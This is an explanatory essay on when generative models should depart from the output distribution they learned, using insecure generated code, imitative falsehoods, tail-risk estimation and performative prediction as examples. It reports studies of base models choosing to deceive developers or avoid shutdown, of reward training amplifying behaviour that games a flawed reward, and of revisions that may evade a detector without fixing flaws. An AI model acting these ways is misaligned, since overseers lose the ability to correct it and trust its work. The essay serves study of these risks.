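# When the likeliest output is harmful: should generative models depart from the distribution they learned?

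## What a learned distribution is, and how a harmful output can be typical of it

A generative model is a program trained on a large collection of examples to produce new text, code, images or sound. It learns from those examples which outputs are probable for a given request, or prompt. A probable output is usually useful, since most of what people write and photograph is harmless and much of it is correct, but for some prompts the probable output is harmful.

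Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a C function that reads n integers from a file and stores them in memory. Models usually reserve the space with `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which requests four bytes per integer. On a system that computes sizes in 32 bits, the result wraps around to zero at 2^32, like an odometer. If n is 2^30 + 1, the program needs 2^32 + 4 bytes, but the multiplication gives 4. The program reserves room for one integer and then writes more than a billion, overwriting whatever lies next in memory. Sizes on a 64-bit system don't wrap at this value, so this input is dangerous mainly on embedded and older hardware. One line that checks n before the multiplication prevents the overrun.

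In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) found the unchecked line in code from all seven widely used models they tested. Their explanation is that C code on the internet overwhelmingly lacks the check. They inferred this from how uniformly the models failed, without inspecting any training data. The inference fits another of their results, that explicitly telling models to guard against overflow hardly changed the rate of memory-allocation flaws.

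### From tokens to whole outputs

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The surrounding software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output y, for a prompt x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

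P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

To use invented numbers for the C function, suppose the model assigns probability 0.9 to starting with the allocation rather than a check, 0.8 to `malloc` after that, and 0.95 to the bare multiplication inside the brackets. That stretch of code then has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. Over a few hundred tokens, the product becomes tiny for nearly every output, including good ones, so the probability of one exact text is rarely informative.

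A model's *learned distribution* for a prompt is the probability it assigns to each possible output. The useful quantity is the probability of a set of texts, which *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) defines as the sum of the probabilities of the outputs in the set. For example, we can add up the probabilities of every version of the function that lacks the check, whatever its variable names and comments. The model's *harmful share* for a prompt is the total probability of all harmful outputs.

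An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. It has no token probabilities to multiply, but a new noise seed gives a new picture for the same prompt, so *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) describes such a model as a distribution over images.

### The likeliest output, the typical output and the likeliest class

"The likeliest output" can mean several things, and *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) distinguishes them using a biased coin. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 100 times. The single likeliest sequence is all heads, with a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^−23. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely. But we still shouldn't expect to see 100 heads, because there is only one such sequence, compared with about 1.4 × 10^28 sequences with 60 heads.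 A typical run mixes heads and tails, and has between 50 and 70 heads with about 97% probability. If we group the sequences by their number of heads, the likeliest group is the one with 60, which has a probability of about 8%.

The distribution assigns probabilities to sequences, but a person decides how to group them into classes. For safety, the classes are harmful and harmless outputs, and here again the likeliest single output may not belong to the likeliest class. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with one stock refusal 10% of the time, and with each of ninety different harmful answers 1% of the time. The refusal is its likeliest output, even though 90% of its answers are harmful. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) makes this point about safety tests that decode a single answer per prompt, where two models may both refuse and still differ substantially in the total probability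 they give to harmful continuations.

The most probable output can also be atypical of the distribution. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, used an exact search to find the most probable output of several language models. For LLaMA-7B, an early open model not trained as an assistant, that output was an empty string for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. They also showed that perfect training would not fix the problem. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, but one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally likely bad texts. Each bad text then has a probability of 10^−13, far above that of any good abstract, so even a perfectly trained model's most probable output would be a bad text. Sampling from the same model would produce a bad text about once in a trillion draws.

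A harmful output is typical of a learned distribution when a large share of samples are harmful. The top-ranked text is little evidence of how large that share is. This also limits the C example, because Blain and Noiseux set their models to take the most probable token at every step, which yields one output for each prompt. Random samples from the same models might include the check more or less often.

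### Comparing one distribution with another

The learned distribution changes with the stage of training. A *base model* is trained only to predict its data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built several, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. *Post-training* is later training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards that shapes how a model behaves. They post-trained their models on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. A post-trained chatbot still assigns probabilities token by token, so it also has a learned distribution, which differs from the base model's. Either kind of model can serve as the *reference model*, the unmodified model against which one measures a safety change.

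Suppose the reference model gives harmful outputs a 60% probability and safe ones 40%, and a safety change shifts these to 10% and 90%. To measure how much the model changed, we need a way to define the distance between the two distributions.

*Total variation* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. Here it is 0.5, because the probability of the harmful set falls from 0.6 to 0.1. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) gives both this definition and an equivalent formula, half the sum of the absolute differences, which here is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

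*KL divergence* is the average log ratio of the first distribution's probabilities to the second's, over samples from the first. With the changed model first, it is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4), or about 0.55. With the reference model first, it is about 0.75, so a KL figure is ambiguous unless its author says which distribution came first. Total variation never exceeds 1, but KL divergence has no upper limit and is infinite if the first distribution allows an output that the second rules out.

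Both calculations treat all harmful outputs as one group and all safe outputs as another, so the distance between the full distributions is at least as large as these figures. It could be larger if the safety change also shifted probabilities among the safe outputs, for instance by making every answer blander.

*Calibration* is how well a model's probabilities match the facts. If a model is calibrated, about 70 of every 100 statements to which it gives a probability of 70% are true. If only 50 are, it is overconfident. A base model is trained to give accurate probabilities for the next token of a text, so it can be well calibrated about which token comes next even when the text is badly wrong about the world.

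### Why harm can be typical

Training data often contain many copies of the same harmful material. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025) traced one flawed piece of code through fifteen years of copying. The code is a small web server that adds whatever path a visitor requests to the name of its public folder and returns the file it finds there. A visitor who puts enough `../` steps in the path can leave that folder and read the machine's private files. The oldest copy they found dates from 2010, and the code later spread to Stack Overflow, a Mozilla document and several programming courses. Commenters warned about the flaw in 2012, 2014 and 2018. Other developers replied that the code was safe, probably because they had tested it with browsers, which remove the `../` steps before sending the request.

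Akhoundali and colleagues automatically ran and attacked candidate projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and confirmed the vulnerability in 1,756 of them. They then asked popular chatbots for a server of this kind, and 76 of the 80 resulting programs were vulnerable. When the requests specified a secure server from the start, 56 of 80 programs were still vulnerable. The chatbots, including GPT-3.5, are now old, and nobody traced a particular output to a particular training file. But if models reproduce their training data, we would expect a distinctive mistake that is common in public code to be common in generated code too.

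Cleaning the data is hard. The Stack v2 is a large public collection of code for training models, and Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, found that even its cleaned, deduplicated version holds files vulnerable to 6,947 catalogued security flaws. They detected a flaw by looking for a later version of the same file that fixed it. That method misses mistakes that nobody ever corrected, which, if Blain and Noiseux are right about C code, include most missing overflow checks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, had already warned of "bad habits" absorbed from insecure training code.

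A behaviour can also be rare in the data overall but common in the part of it that a prompt selects. Few documents describe an AI deciding whether to deceive its makers, but many of those that do are science fiction or warnings about AI risk. Tice and colleagues tested whether such text affects a model's behaviour by training four base models that differed only in their text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the model trained with most discussion of AI filtered out, and 9% for the one trained with that discussion left in and synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs added at about 1% of the data.

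With two options, 45% is close to chance, so the experiment does not show that the base model favours misbehaviour. Adding stories of misaligned AIs had little effect. The rate rose to 51% on questions that the stories covered and did not change on questions held back from them. The drop from 45% to 9% is harder to dismiss, and the rate on the held-back questions fell similarly, from 40% to 6%. A small part of the data had a large influence because the prompt made it relevant. Tice and colleagues call the result an "alignment prior", the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt assigns it a persona.

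Code depends on the prompt in much the same way. Blain and Noiseux asked models for a security review of 89 flawed programs that the same models had written, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Presumably, models imitate programmers' ordinary writing when the prompt requests a function, and the writing of programmers looking for bugs when it requests a review.

Finally, the data may over-represent harm relative to the world, because people write about what is unusual. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with press coverage of those causes. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of the deaths but received 7% of the coverage. Homicide caused less than 1% of the deaths, but its share of New York Times coverage was 43 times its share of deaths.

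Text exaggerates how often rare events happen, and early language models exaggerated it further, though a model could in principle correct for this. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) estimated the real frequencies of actions and events ranging from breathing to being murdered, then compared them with word counts in a large corpus and with the scores of three language models. The models were further from real life than the word counts were, with a KL divergence of 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, against 2.94 for the word counts. When asked what happened after a man turned on a faucet, one version of GPT-2 continued with his blood spraying everywhere.

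Larger models seem to do better, at least on some tests. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked much bigger models, including PaLM and GPT-3, for the typical colours of everyday objects, and concluded that scale alone can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. Colours are a mild test, though, and the result does not show how often such a model adds violence to a scene that would have none in real life.

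It matters which of these causes is at work. A model that leaves out the overflow check may accurately reflect how people write C, in which case a safer answer is less faithful to what it learned. A model that fills an ordinary street with murders matches its training text but misrepresents real streets, so a safer answer might also be more realistic. The purpose of the output matters too. *Making the Most of your Model* gives the example of replying to a Reddit comment, where jokes and insults are good outputs if the aim is to simulate a Reddit user, but bad ones if the aim is to help the commenter. When harmful outputs are typical for a prompt, what should the model produce instead, and how much realism, calibration or honesty does it lose by doing so?

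## Measuring how probable the harmful output is

Before changing a model, we need to know how likely the unmodified model is to produce harmful output on a given prompt. That probability is a sum over too many possible outputs to calculate exactly, so evaluators estimate it by sampling. They choose a test for harm and check how often that test is wrong. They then run the unmodified model many times on the same prompt, with no safety filter or added safety instructions, and count the harmful outputs.

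### Counting samples

The measured probability of a harmful output depends on the sampling settings. *Temperature* sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before each draw. At temperature 1, samples follow the learned distribution. At temperature 0, the model always takes its most probable token (greedy decoding), so repeated runs give essentially one output. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and found no harmful outputs at temperature 0.7 but four at temperature 1.

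Suppose 386 of 1,000 samples are harmful, which matches the unsafe rate of one text diffusion model. The estimated harmful share is 38.6%, with a standard error of √(0.386 × 0.614 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 35.6% to 41.6%.

This shortcut is unreliable when the count is close to zero. Nazeri and colleagues instead use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which works for any count. If none of n samples is harmful, the 95% interval runs from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For 1,000 harmless samples, the upper end is 0.37%, so the result is compatible with as many as 3,700 harmful outputs per million requests.

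Neither interval allows for mistakes by the test itself. If p is the true harmful share, m the fraction of harmful outputs that the test misses, and f the fraction of safe outputs that it wrongly flags, then:

measured rate = p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

A test that is accurate enough to measure common harms can be useless for rare ones. Suppose a test misses 10% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A measured rate of 38.6% then implies a true share of 39.5%, because the errors nearly cancel. But if the true share were 0.1%, the same test would give a rate of about 5.1%, and nearly all the flagged outputs would be safe.

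Tests can also give very different results. Blain and Noiseux ran several on the same 250 generated programs. Their own tool flagged 64.8% of them, while Semgrep and Bandit, two established security scanners, together flagged 7.6%.

Once we have a rate, we still need to specify whether it is the probability of a token, a whole output or a class of outputs. Suppose a model begins its answer to a dangerous question with "Yes" 60% of the time, then picks evenly among ten harmful continuations. The other 40% of the time, it gives the same refusal, which begins with "No". Its most probable first token is "Yes", and the harmful class has a probability of 60%. But its most probable whole output is the refusal, at 40%, since each harmful answer has a probability of only 6%. Greedy decoding would still start with "Yes" and return one of the harmful answers.

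Anyone with access to the token probabilities can see which token is most probable. Finding the most probable complete output requires a search, and greedy decoding may miss it, as it does here. Sampling estimates the probability of all harmful outputs combined, which is usually what matters for safety because users receive samples.

### How often generated code is insecure

Blain and Noiseux wrote 500 prompts for ordinary programming tasks with security implications, 100 in each of five areas, and gave them to seven models. Their tool searched the 3,500 resulting programs for suspicious patterns. Where it could, it passed the code to Z3, a solver that looks for an input that triggers the flaw. It flagged 55.8% of the programs, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. The rate also varied by area:

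| Area | Programs flagged as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

Z3 found a triggering input for 1,055 programs, or about 30% of the total. The remaining findings rest on pattern matching. For an overflow, Z3 can assign n any 32-bit value, so its proof shows that a dangerous input exists but not that an attacker could supply it. Blain and Noiseux tried to exploit seven selected flaws and succeeded with six.

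The models used greedy decoding, so the 55.8% figure is the proportion of greedy outputs that the tool flagged. It doesn't measure the harmful share, because a model that writes the unsafe version 51% of the time when sampled could get the same score as one that writes it 99% of the time.

Asking for secure code made little difference. In a separate experiment with 50 prompts and five models, the number of vulnerable programs fell from 162 of 250 (64.8%) to 152 (60.8%) when the models were told to follow security best practices and guard against overflow. That difference could easily be chance. Mistral Large improved by 12 points and Llama 3.3 got 2 points worse, but with 50 programs per model, 12 points is only six programs. Code for authentication and cryptography improved modestly.

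The nearly unchanged rate for memory allocation fits Blain and Noiseux's training-data explanation, but the experiment can't rule out others. For example, the models had instructions to return complete, runnable code without commentary, which may have favoured short programs with few checks. A stronger test would train two otherwise identical models, one on code with the overflow checks added, and compare how often each leaves them out.

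A broader set of tasks gives a lower rate. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave 1,404 prompts in eight programming languages to five open code models. On average, 29% of the programs were insecure, with rates for individual models between 27% and 32%. Their detector matches code against fixed rules, so it misses any flaw the rules don't cover. But they also counted incomplete programs and plain-English replies as insecure, which raises the rate.

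The rate of secure code varied widely by type of flaw. The typical model wrote secure code 85% to 90% of the time for hard-coded passwords and several other flaws with standard fixes. The rate was 10% to 35% for path traversal, the `../` flaw that spread through public code for fifteen years, and for a few others. Insecure code is therefore the usual result for some kinds of request, although most code overall is secure.

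Specific feedback helped more than general advice had in the other study. When Datta and colleagues showed each model its own program and the weaknesses the detector had found, the share of insecure programs fell from 29% to 23% after one revision and to 21% after three. But the same detector produced both the feedback and the final score, so some revisions may have removed the pattern it looks for without fixing the flaw.

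### Common falsehoods and model size

The best-known evidence that models learn harmful answers from people comes from *TruthfulQA*, for which Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is probable under the training data. They expected larger models to give more of these answers because larger models fit the data better.

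At the time, larger versions of GPT-3 gave fewer true answers to the questions. The share fell from 37.0% at 350 million parameters to 31.9% at 1.3 billion, 23.6% at 6.7 billion and 20.4% at 175 billion. The best model and prompt tested reached 58%, against 94% for a person with internet access. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror" and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

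The comparison is flawed because Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. Small models often met this standard by saying nothing useful, as in the mirror example. Answers that were both true and informative made up 14.2% of the smallest model's output and 18.2% of the largest's. Larger models seem mainly to have replaced empty answers with false ones.

The questions were also deliberately hard. Lin and colleagues discarded candidates that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437 questions, and then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The model scored somewhat higher on the untested questions, but its score was still low. Two further checks support their explanation. When they turned each question into ordinary trivia by changing one to three words, larger models did better than smaller ones. The original trend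 also persisted when they sampled at temperature 1, so greedy decoding did not cause it.

The trend did not last. An update to the paper added newer models, including the post-trained InstructGPT, whose scores on a multiple-choice version of the test rose again at the largest sizes. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families. In most families, truthfulness fell with size up to some point and then rose. The turning point was about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, with wide uncertainty, and 7 billion for Falcon. Phi and Qwen3 showed no decline at any size tested. Amin attributes this largely to more careful selection of training data, but acknowledges that other changes between Qwen generations could have contributed. If this pattern is general, GPT-3's turning point must be unusually high, since its truthfulness was still falling at 175 billion parameters.

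It has also become less clear what a multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA measures. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Lin, Chua and Evans (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, responded with a version that offers only two answers. But *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six surface features, such as length and hedging, still identify the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question. For example, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Removing the most revealing pairs left 476 of 790 and reduced this accuracy to 52.2%, close to chance.

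These flaws weaken comparisons that rely on multiple-choice scores, which may include Amin's. They don't undermine the original GPT-3 result, which came from people judging written answers.

### From average rates to single prompts

TruthfulQA selected questions for which false answers were likely. In other studies, measured rates of harmful output are often below one half, including 29% insecure programs in Datta and colleagues' study, 38.6% for the text diffusion model, and 45% misaligned choices by the base model that Tice and colleagues trained on ordinary web text. For prompts like these, it would be wrong to assume that the most probable kind of output is harmful.

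Assuming the opposite would also be wrong, because each figure is an average over many prompts. If a model has a harmful share of 97% on three prompts and zero on seven others, its average is 29%. A safety change justified by that average would be unnecessary for the seven and may be too weak for the three. Someone who claims that harm is the most probable outcome has to show it for the particular prompt.

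When harm is common, a few samples are enough to conclude that most outputs are harmful. If 15 of 20 samples are harmful, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the harmful share runs from about 51% to 91%, so the lower bound is just above one half. With 14 of 20, the interval includes one half.

### Harms too rare to count

The rarer harmful outputs are, the more samples we need to estimate their share. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, estimating that share with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about a million samples for a single prompt.

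Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single output can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. For each request, they compared the model's greedy output with 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples |
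|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on greedy outputs, but not after repeated sampling. However, the last column depends heavily on the judge, which was another language model. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" output even from a perfectly safe model. Only 17.9% of requests did for Olmo, so the judge's false-alarm rate on Olmo's outputs must have been much lower, at most about 2 in 100,000 if it was the same for every request. The rate could be higher for other models.

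**Importance sampling.** Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by drawing them from an unsafe version of the model, then correcting for the difference. They create this version with activation steering, adding a vector to the model's internal state that makes harmful answers more likely. For k samples y₁, …, y_k from the unsafe version, the estimate is:

harmful share ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P_original(yᵢ | x) / P_unsafe(yᵢ | x)

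Here h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. Suppose 100 of 500 samples are harmful, and each harmful sample is 2,000 times more probable under the unsafe version than under the original. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful output, so together they count as 0.05. Dividing by the 500 samples gives an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000.

The correction works only if the unsafe version can produce every harmful output that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into each step, or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. In practice, the two models must also fail in similar ways. If the original model's typical failures are very rare in the unsafe version, a few hundred samples will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low. The method also needs a reliable judge and access to the model's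 weights.

In tests, the method's estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison only checks the method's accuracy when at least around 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful. The method also produced much smaller estimates, including 5 × 10^−12 for one request to Phi-4, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter more than the precision of the estimate. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated share of harmful outputs was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one rephrasing of it. An estimate therefore applies only to the exact prompt measured, and an evaluator who cares about a kind of request should measure many versions of it.

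With enough versions of a request, we can forecast the worst case. If 99% of prompts have a harmful share below some threshold, the probability that at least one of 100 new prompts exceeds it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This assumes the new prompts resemble the old ones. Angell and colleagues' forecasts were accurate, but they appear to have split the rephrasings at random, so versions of the same request probably fell on both sides of the split.

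Another approach extrapolates from blends of the original model and a copy whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token, a blend uses a weighted average of the two models' scores. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful when the original has a weight of 0.4, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.8. The share falls tenfold with each step, so extending this trend to a weight of 1 gives an estimate of 0.01% for the original model alone. All the samples come from blends that still produce harmful outputs fairly often.

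The estimate is reliable only if the logarithm of the harmful share continues in a straight line. This is roughly true of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, once the share is below one half, but it may not hold elsewhere. As with importance sampling, the altered copy must also fail in the same ways as the original. Otherwise the line describes the copy's failures rather than the original's.

**Sound lower bounds.** Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on the harmful share instead of estimating it. They treat a model's possible outputs as a tree that branches at every token, and search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When the test flags a partial output as harmful, they add that branch's probability to a running total. Since the branches don't overlap, the total cannot exceed the true harmful share, however poor the search is.

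The guarantee covers only what the test counts as harmful. It also assumes that once an output becomes harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless. This is reasonable for text that reveals a dangerous instruction but less so for code, where a later line may validate a file path before the program uses it. In three of the four experiments, the test was a list of forbidden words, so an answer that mentioned one of them in a warning would count as harmful.

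In the remaining experiment, they asked Llama 3.2 3B for the best ways to rob a bank. At temperature 0.4, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, ordinary sampling found nothing harmful and gave an interval from zero to 10% for the probability of a harmful output. The tree search gave a lower bound of 1.3 × 10^−6. That would prove that the model exceeds a developer's limit of one harmful output in a million, provided the test is right. But a lower bound can't show that a model meets such a limit. That requires an upper bound, and getting one that low with ordinary sampling would take about 3.7 million samples with no harmful output.

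## Deciding whether the model should depart from what it learned

A high harmful share is a reason to consider changing a model, but the right output depends on what the output is for. It might be to forecast or report something, to depict or simulate it, to state a fact, or to act or advise. Someone could ask the same model four things about the missing overflow check in C code:

- How often do programmers leave the check out? This asks for a report, and the accurate answer is probably "usually".
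- Write a typical beginner's program for a class on finding bugs. This asks for a depiction, which should leave the check out.
- Is `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` safe for every n? This asks for a fact, and the answer is no, however many programmers assume otherwise.
- Write this function for a product we are about to ship. This asks the model to act, and the code should include the check.

One model can give all four answers without contradiction. Reporting that a harm is likely is different from producing it, so we can change what a model does while keeping its reports accurate. The models Blain and Noiseux tested already show part of this separation, since they wrote flawed programs and then identified most of them as vulnerable.

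But training that changes a model's behaviour can also change its estimates. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the probability that something would go well and, separately, that it would go badly. The two answers should add up to 100%. Across matched pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training lowered the average sum by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and raised it by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. They call a sum above 100% optimism, but overestimating failure raises the sum as much as overestimating success does, so the score alone shows inconsistency, not optimism. When a scenario stated the true rate, the models repeated it correctly, so supplying a known frequency helps.

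Many prompts need no decision about whether to depart from the learned distribution, because their average risk is already below the chosen limit. Lee and colleagues show that the distribution must change for every prompt above that limit, and only for those.

### The case for fidelity

*Distributional fidelity* is how closely a changed model's output probabilities match those of the reference model. The clearest reason to want it is to simulate a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. The intended uses include piloting surveys and simulating social systems. If 30% of a town's residents would oppose housing refugees, about 30% of the simulated residents should too. If the model removed those answers as harmful,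 a town council relying on the simulation would expect support that doesn't exist. Post-training may already cause some of this distortion, since *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) found that it made models worse at simulating people on the questions where people disagreed most.

Sorensen and colleagues also value pluralism for its own sake, and argue that AI systems should reflect the diversity of human values. This is a weaker reason for matching the learned distribution when the model is giving advice. Suppose 20% of a population believes a false claim about a drug. A distributionally pluralistic model would give that claim as its answer to one user in five. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model will often repeat a common opinion even if it is harmful, and suggest limiting its answers to reasonable ones. A model could also say that about a fifth of people believe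 the claim and that it is false, which represents the population without misleading anyone.

The learned distribution may not match any real population, because text on the internet over-represents people who write a lot of it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating whose judgments a model should reflect, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. Anyone who defends a model's distribution as a fair picture of public opinion should therefore first compare it with survey data.

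Another argument for fidelity is that whoever defines harm may be wrong or biased. A filter for abusive language might delete a victim's account of abuse. Sorensen and colleagues note that choosing which answers count as reasonable can be subjective or arbitrary. But keeping the learned distribution doesn't avoid such judgments, because somebody also chose the training data. I think the objection matters most where people disagree about what is harmful, as with political satire, and hardly at all for memory overflows. It is a reason to prefer narrow definitions that outsiders can check, such as code with a flaw that a solver proves an input can trigger, over broad ones like "offensive".

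### Closeness to a trusted model as a safeguard

Safety can also be a reason to stay close to the learned distribution. Developers often post-train a model to maximise a reward, a score that only imperfectly captures what they want, so the model may find bad outputs that score well. To guard against this, they commonly penalise KL divergence from the reference model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that this amounts to reweighting the reference model's probabilities by the reward.

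Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why KL divergence suits this purpose. Suppose a trusted model takes some disastrous action one time in a million, and reward training raises this to one time in two. The KL divergence of the changed model from the trusted one is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.999999), or about 6.2. The earlier safety change, which cut harmful outputs from 60% to 10%, had a KL divergence of only 0.55. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases, so a limit on total variation would treat the two changes as equally large.

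A KL limit is only as good a safeguard as the base model it keeps the trained model close to. The base model imitates the people who wrote its data, but Cohen and colleagues argue that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to those people. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator gives some probability to actions the people would never take, because it can't rule them out. Reward training can then amplify those actions. Simple behaviours are especially easy to amplify, because an imitator that favours simple explanations gives them more probability. For an idealised imitator, Cohen and colleagues prove that a modest KL limit can allow behaviour that scores close to the maximum on a flawed reward. More training data hardly helps, because the limit needed to exclude such behaviour rises extremely slowly as data is added.

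Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open base model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a short chat and rewarded it when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL limit of 20 for the whole chat, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing too. With a limit of 10, it did so only some of the time. A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 chats (e^10). They doubt that even this fraction of real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the base model's teaching above that of the agent with the limit of 20 in 89% of cases.

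This evidence is only suggestive. The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody could build. The experiment produced a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe, and it didn't test the claim that the highest-scoring behaviours are usually simple. Cohen and colleagues proposed an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but they had no practical way to build one.

The argument gives little reason to keep a harm that is already typical of the reference model. If 60% of the reference model's outputs are harmful, a tight KL limit keeps harmful outputs common. The argument does support leaving everything else alone while removing the harm, so that the training doesn't introduce something worse.

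### The case for departing

People often write things they wouldn't endorse. Presumably none of the developers who copied the vulnerable web server wanted strangers to read their private files, so a model that reproduces the flaw in their code isn't doing what they intended. This argument doesn't apply to insults or propaganda, because their authors meant them. In those cases, the reason for a model to depart from what it learned must be the harm to other people.

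When training text exaggerates harm, as news coverage does with homicide, departing from it can also make a model more accurate, but only if we have evidence of what actually happens. Making every output less violent could instead make some outputs less accurate, such as a forecast for a war zone.

Finally, outputs can change what happens. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, uses the term *performative prediction* for predictions that can alter the reality they describe. In medicine, this can make an accurate prediction harmful. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier but respond better to the treatment. Here is a version with invented numbers:

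| Tumour | Six-month survival with radiotherapy | Six-month survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 65% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

Suppose a hospital has always given radiotherapy to every tumour patient. A model trained on its records correctly predicts 70% survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital then reserves radiotherapy for patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%, so the new rule denies radiotherapy to the patients it helps most. The gap between the groups widens from 30 points to 50, which makes the model better at distinguishing likely survivors from the rest. A hospital that monitored only this ability would conclude that the model was working well.

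A calibration check would show that something had changed, because the model still predicts 40% survival where only 20% of patients now survive. But good calibration wouldn't show that the model was useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, if such a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, either nobody's treatment changed or the changes made no difference to survival.

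The loop can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical model that denies patients ECMO, a form of life support that oxygenates blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. If the model excludes people who have had stem-cell transplants, their survival may worsen. If ECMO then improves, nobody will notice that it could now save them.

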